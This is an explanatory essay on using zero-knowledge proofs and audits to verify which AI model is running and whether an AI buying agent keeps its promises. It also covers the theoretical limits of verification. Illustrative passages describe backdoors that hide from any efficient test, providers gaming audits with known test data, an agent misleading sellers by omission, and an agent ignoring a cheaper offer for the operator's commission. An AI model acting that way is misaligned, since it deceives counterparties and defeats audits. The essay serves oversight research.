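FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, hosted the AViD workshop with the Center for AI Safety on 17 May 2026, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out one application, proving which version of a model is running, as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor's test results apply only to the version tested, and a provider can change the model afterwards without telling anyone.

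With zero-knowledge proofs, a version check could work as follows:

1. The provider publishes a weight commitment c and proves that the replies the auditor receives during testing came from those weights.
2. The auditor publishes her results together with c.
3. Once the model is in service, the provider keeps a log of its replies and commits to it at regular intervals.
4. The auditor picks replies from the log at random, and the provider proves that they also came from c.

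If a proof is missing or refers to other weights, customers can no longer rely on the test results. The auditor needs only a small sample of replies. Proving 1,000 replies would cost about $8, the same as for the practice negotiations, no matter how many the provider served. If the provider had used another model for 1% of its replies, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 audits. The replies and their prompts would have to fit within FlashProve's limit, and the log would have to be complete. The workshop held a separate session on secure logging.

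Anthropic also proposes uses for regulators. As Razzaq lists them, these include confirming that hardware is serving a model to users and enforcing a rule that providers serve only approved models. The first use could support limits on the pace of AI development, because chips answering requests are not training a new model. A proof of a single reply cannot establish that a company's chips are occupied this way. A regulator would also have to know how many chips the company has and add up the work that the proofs account for, without counting any of it twice. This use depends on rules that are still at the proposal stage. Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a policy framework on the pace of development or explain why it has decided not to.

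Research on verifying international agreements on AI concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which leaves smaller users alone. Verification between governments would be harder because each would want evidence about the other's data centers without giving up its own secrets, and would have to assume that the other might tamper with its machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore considers certificates from trusted hardware insufficient on their own against a state that controls the building. Inspectors could also measure power use with sensors outside the machines. The readings would be crude, which helps protect commercial secrets, but they could still reveal large undeclared activity.

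Zero-knowledge proofs would suit rival states because neither has to trust the other's hardware. But inspectors would need other ways to find an undeclared data center.

### Who checks, and who pays

| Case | Status | Who checks | If the check fails or is missing | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's inference verification | Prototype on production systems | Anthropic | Not published; presumably an internal investigation | Anthropic |
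| FlashProve | Public research code | Any client with the weight commitment | The client decides | Provider for proving, client for checking |
| Attestable | Announced, with alpha results | Whoever receives the reply | No published terms | Investors, so far |
| Trusted hardware | In commercial use | The client's software | It can withhold the prompt | Provider, in lost throughput, and perhaps its customers |
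| Blockchain contract | Designs and prototypes | The network | The payment does not go through | Whoever submits the proof |
| Space and Time | Launched in November 2026 | The agent that asked for the figure | The agent can reject the figure | No published breakdown |
| Version check by an auditor | Proposed | Auditor | Test results no longer apply | Undecided |
| International agreement | Research | Other governments | States would have to negotiate this | Undecided |

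The amount of computation required is the clearest obstacle. At FlashProve's speed, proving everything that passes through OpenRouter would occupy roughly 2.6 million H100s around the clock. Proving only 0.5% of it, the upper estimate for trusted hardware's share, would still take 13,000. However, proving time has fallen quickly. According to Constantin, the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, compared with about a minute for FlashProve. Bing-Jyue Chen described similar progress at the AViD workshop, whose report calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

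Trusted hardware requires much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but its users have to trust the manufacturer's handling of its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Anthropic has published tests of FlashProve only on Maverick, so another provider would also have to adapt the prover to its own model and serving system. It would have to tell customers which commitment belongs to which model version and publish a new commitment with every update. A customer who accepted a commitment from an attacker's website could receive valid proofs about the attacker's model.

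Customers may not want proofs enough to pay for them. Trusted hardware slows inference only slightly, yet services based on it have a tiny share of OpenRouter's traffic. This suggests that few customers choose a provider for its certificates, though the evidence is weak because these services mainly sell privacy and may not offer the models people want. The provider has a stronger reason to pay, since it loses most if an intruder alters its model. But it already has the weights, so it can use cheaper checks that are not zero-knowledge.

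## From a valid proof to good conduct

Suppose every proof that the operator publishes about its buying agent is valid. Before the client can conclude that the agent behaves well, she needs four further premises:

1. The committed weights are the ones that someone evaluated.
2. The formal statement captures the promise.
3. What held in the audit holds in use.
4. A proof covers every relevant action.

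She also needs the data in each proof to be true, because a valid proof about an invented quote shows nothing.

How many of the four premises the client has to establish depends on the promise. For the spending limit, a payment service can demand a rule proof with each order. It then doesn't matter which model made the offer or how that model did in an audit, so she needs only the premises about the statement and about coverage. If the operator also promises that its agent negotiates honestly, she needs all four, because nobody knows how to attach a proof of honesty to an email and she has to rely on an evaluation of the model.

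### The weights that the auditor tested

The version check can establish the first premise. In this check, an auditor publishes her results together with the weight commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or deny claims. Each customer can demand a proof that the model used on his claim is the one that passed the audit.

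This use is the strongest argument for proofs of inference because it works with any evaluation, including those that nobody could carry out inside a proof. An auditor could ask experienced buyers to read 1,000 of the agent's negotiations and judge whether it was honest. The proofs would only have to show that the agent's replies came from the committed weights.

An agent's behaviour depends on the operator's standing instructions and the tools it can use as well as on its weights, so the operator should commit to all three and include them in the statement. The auditor should also test the version of the model that the proofs cover. If she tests the floating-point model but the proofs cover the whole-number surrogate, her results apply to a slightly different model.

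A valid proof also does not show how much computation the provider spent on a reply. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes this as a limit on what customers may assume, not a flaw in soundness. A client who pays extra for a large model should therefore judge it by how well it bargains, not by its advertised size.

### Promises that fit in a formula

The spending limit can be written as a formula in which the price p must be at most the limit L, but someone has to decide what counts as the price. If L is €10,000 and the formula uses the list price, the agent can order a centrifuge for €9,900 plus €400 for delivery and still produce a valid proof, even though the client pays €300 more than she allowed.

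Honesty is much harder to define formally. The operator might define it as "every factual claim in the agent's emails matches a signed record". If the agent holds a signed quote of €9,200 for a used machine, it could meet this definition by telling the seller that another supplier has quoted €9,200, without mentioning that the machine is used. A rule against misleading omissions would have to specify which omissions mislead, and that depends on what the seller already knows and cares about. Good faith is harder still, because it depends on intentions and on the customs of a trade. People can often agree on whether a particular negotiator acted in good faith, but they have no formula that gives the same answers.

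The operator also has an incentive to choose a definition that its agent happens to satisfy. Gabbay calls the distance between a formal rule and its aim the "specification gap", and argues that mathematics and cryptography cannot close it alone. The same problem arises in treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a model must score below some level on a test of dangerous abilities. Even if inspectors established the score beyond doubt, experts would still have to work out whether a low score means the model is safe.

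A proof of inference shows only which model produced an output, so it needs no definition of honesty. The proof is still valid if the model writes a lie or if an insurer's model wrongly denies a claim.

A valid proof of a bad decision is still useful evidence. A seller who finds that the €9,200 quote was for a used machine can show a court that the operator's published model wrote the misleading email, so the operator can't blame a forger or another company's model. For this to work, the operator should also sign the proof, because anyone who stole the weights could make a valid one too. The seller should insist on getting the proof before relying on the email, since the operator would have little reason to provide it afterwards. The court still has to decide whether the email was dishonest and what the operator owes.

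Gabbay also suggests recording which version of a policy applied to each action. If the list-price rule turns out to be a mistake, the client can then find out who approved it and when.

### Why no method can check every program

No general method can remove the need for audits by proving that an agent behaves well in every possible conversation. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

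The theorem builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose that someone had a perfect checker that could tell whether any given buying agent would ever overspend. She could use it as follows:

1. Take any program P.
2. Write an agent that first runs P. If P stops, the agent offers the seller €1 million. Until then, it offers nothing.
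3. Ask the checker whether this agent ever overspends.

The agent overspends exactly when P stops, so she could use the checker to find out whether P stops. No algorithm can determine this for every P, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The same argument works if the agent tells a lie instead of offering €1 million.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some chosen standard. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed for the purpose. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems from parts already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always stop.

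The operator could enforce the spending limit by placing a short program between the model and the payment service to block any payment above the limit. Anyone could check that program, however complicated the model was. This approach is harder to apply to honesty, because the program would need a test for dishonest emails.

### Finite networks and hard questions

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The operator could in principle try every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵¹²⁰ texts of 1,024 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker with access only to a model's answers may have to try all of them.

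A checker with access to the weights can do better than one without it, because a ReLU network is a linear formula for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, and standard methods can quickly check whether that formula ever breaks a simple rule. The difficulty is that 1,000 neurons can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

Verification programs try to avoid checking every combination of neurons being on or off. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach, called branch and bound. The program first computes bounds on the output, as CROWN does. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it picks a neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It repeats this until it has settled every case or runs out of time. At worst, the number of cases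 doubles with every neuron it splits.

There is probably no way to avoid this entirely. Finding an input that makes a ReLU network break a rule is an NP-complete problem. Such an input is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons.

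Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that several other properties are about as hard to check. One is counterfactual fairness, which means that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Another is non-interference, which means that the output reveals nothing about a private part of the input. The client might want non-interference so that the seller cannot work out her spending limit from the agent's offers.

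These results matter for zero-knowledge proofs because the prover needs a witness. A single conversation in which an agent overspends is enough to prove that it sometimes does, but to prove that it never overspends, the operator needs a certificate that covers all conversations. Unless finding violations is much easier than most researchers believe, some safe networks have no certificate short enough to use. A better proof system would not help with such a network, because the operator would have no witness to put into it.

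An agent also runs its model many times, and what it writes at one step becomes part of the input for the next. Bournez and colleagues show that a small network whose output becomes its next input can run any computer program if its numbers can have unlimited digits. The network stores the program's memory as a single number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The memory 101, for example, becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between these ranges lets the network read the first digit reliably.

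The difficulty of checking such a network depends on how many steps the checker must consider:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can one pass through a ReLU network break a rule? | NP-complete |
| Can repeated passes break it within a small number of steps? | NP-complete |
| Can they break it within an exponentially large number of steps? | NEXP-complete, so no method is fast in every case |
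| Can they ever break it? | Undecidable |

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a real network can reach only a finite number of states, and even the last question can be answered in principle. But an agent can also save notes to files and read them later, which gives it far more memory than the network alone. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that some questions about a network's behavior over time are undecidable when it keeps interacting with its surroundings.

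Converting a network to whole numbers for a zero-knowledge proof does not make its behaviour easier to certify. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), checking whether whole-number networks satisfy rules about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder.

These theorems all concern the worst case, and a network trained for a useful task may be much easier to check than one built to be difficult. However, Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that the problem stays hard on average even after small random changes to every weight, so the difficult networks are not isolated cases.

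The annual competition for verification programs gives a better idea of what is practical. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. Most of the questions concern small regions of inputs. In one set of tests, programs had to show that a network would classify a small image the same way if each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of its range. These networks are transformers, the type behind language models, but they have only about 70,000 parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick has more than five million times as many.

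Verification programs may improve quickly, as one team built the runner-up in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues from the hardness results that nobody can, in general, reliably certify a system's alignment across open-ended use. This is too pessimistic about the spending limit, which the operator can enforce with a short program outside the model. It is fair about honesty at present, and a faster verification program would still need a formula that defines honesty.

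### What an audit of fresh cases shows

An auditor who cannot check every conversation can check a sample. The proofs discussed so far show how a model did on that sample, while the client wants to know about conversations that have not happened yet. Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure certification scheme by its guarantees about the whole distribution of cases from which the sample comes. The scheme must still be binding and zero-knowledge, and it must meet two further requirements:

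- **Completeness:** an honest provider whose model has the property almost always passes.
- **Relaxed soundness:** if the model lacks even a slightly weaker version of the property across the whole distribution, it almost always fails, whatever the provider does.

The new requirement, relaxed soundness, is weaker than ordinary soundness because no finite sample can separate a model that just meets a standard from one that just misses it.

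Luck and colleagues prove that a simple protocol meets all four requirements. As in zkLLMPoT, the provider first commits to the model, and the auditor then draws random test cases for the proof. This order keeps the test cases independent of the model. Luck and colleagues found that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can pass with over 99% accuracy using a model that is less than 30% accurate on new cases. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, because the proof about the audit data is true. Most of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed either did not specify when the provider sees the audit data or assumed that the provider was honest.

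They also work out how large the sample must be. Suppose the client will accept an error rate of t. The auditor passes the model if its error rate in the sample is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. A model that passes then has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ, except with probability at most

2 exp(−2nδ²),

where n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2%, this probability is below 0.1%. If the client will accept misleading statements in 1% of negotiations, the agent passes with up to 3% in the sample, and she can be confident that the true rate is at most 5%.

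For serious violations, the auditor will want a much lower rate, so she can require that the sample contain no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a clean result shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, a shortcut called the rule of three.

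At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that takes a million actions could commit about 3,000 violations, since the expected number of violations is the rate multiplied by the number of actions (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the audit can't show that.

| Clean test cases | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Violations in a million actions | Cost of the proofs |
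|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | $4 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | $8 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | $16 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $78 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $23,000 |

The costs are based on FlashProve's speed for full batches, a price of $3 per GPU-hour, and cases of at most 1,024 tokens. A large company could afford even three million proofs. It would be much harder to find three million realistic negotiations that the operator has never seen, and to judge whether the agent was honest in each.

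Existing safety tests are too small to reliably detect rare harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of harmful requests, the largest of which has 2,100. If a model gave a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests, it would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, more than any of the eight sets contains.

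An operator could also keep submitting agents until one passes. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-case audit. If the operator submitted 20 such agents, each with its own commitment and a fresh sample, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. The auditor should therefore publish failures as well as passes, or demand larger samples after each failure.

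The calculation also counts every violation equally. An agent that exceeds its limit by €10 once in a thousand purchases does little harm, but one that spends €1 million once in a thousand purchases could bankrupt its client. If neither violation appeared in the sample, the audit results would not distinguish the two agents.

### When use differs from the audit

A more basic problem is that real conversations may not come from the same distribution as the test cases. Sellers choose what they write, and they benefit if the agent makes a mistake. If a seller finds a message that makes the agent accept any price, he can send it every time and share it with other sellers. A violation that appeared in one in a million test conversations could then occur in half of the real ones.

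More sophisticated statistics do not remove this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method in which an auditor keeps an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, and stops testing once that limit is low enough. The guarantee holds only if all cases come independently from a single distribution.

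A dishonest developer could also make a model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger. Wurm cites work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide such a backdoor from any efficient test. An auditor who samples ordinary conversations at random would almost never hit the trigger.

One response is to draw test cases from actual use. In the version check, the auditor already picks replies at random from the operator's log, and she could also judge whether they were honest. This guarantees realistic cases, which include whatever tricks sellers have found. But the auditor would discover violations only after they had harmed someone, and she would need permission to read private correspondence. Luck and colleagues list continuous auditing of this kind as one of three options. The others are to gather new test data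 for every audit, or to use further cryptography to hide the data from the provider during the audit.

These problems affect every audit, with or without zero-knowledge proofs. A proof doesn't make the sample larger or more realistic, but a commitment and regular proofs of inference ensure that the 0.3% limit still applies to the model in use. If a seller discovers a message that defeats the agent and that the audit missed, everyone can also tell from the commitment which version has the weakness and which clients were using it.

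### Actions without a proof

Suppose the agent's emails are all honest and each comes with a valid proof. The operator could still run a second system that makes misleading phone calls to sellers. The proofs would not reveal the calls, because each proof covers one output and cannot show that there were no others.

Whether this matters depends on who controls how an action takes effect. In Gabbay's scheme, the receiving system rejects any action that arrives without a valid certificate. A payment service can apply this rule to every payment it handles, and a seller can ignore all phone calls and any email without a proof, so unproved actions have no effect on them. But the client cannot make every seller follow the rule, and a seller may choose to act on a phone call that benefits him.

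Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for international agreements, between checking the uses of computing power that a state has declared and checking that it has no undeclared ones. The second task involves both accounting for everything that happens in known data centers and making sure that there are no hidden ones. Zero-knowledge proofs can help with the declared uses. For the rest, Baker and colleagues consider devices that monitor traffic between chips, power meters, interviews with staff, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. A client has fewer options if she suspects her operator, but an employee might tell her about the phone calls.

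An agent can behave badly by doing nothing. Suppose another supplier emails the agent an offer of €8,000 for the same centrifuge, and the agent ignores it because the operator earns a commission from the first seller. The agent has taken no action that would need a proof. To catch this, the operator's mail server could give each incoming email a number and return a signed receipt to the sender. If the client later heard about the cheaper offer, the supplier's receipt would prove the email had arrived. She could then demand the agent's reply to that number, with its proof, and the operator would have to admit there was none.
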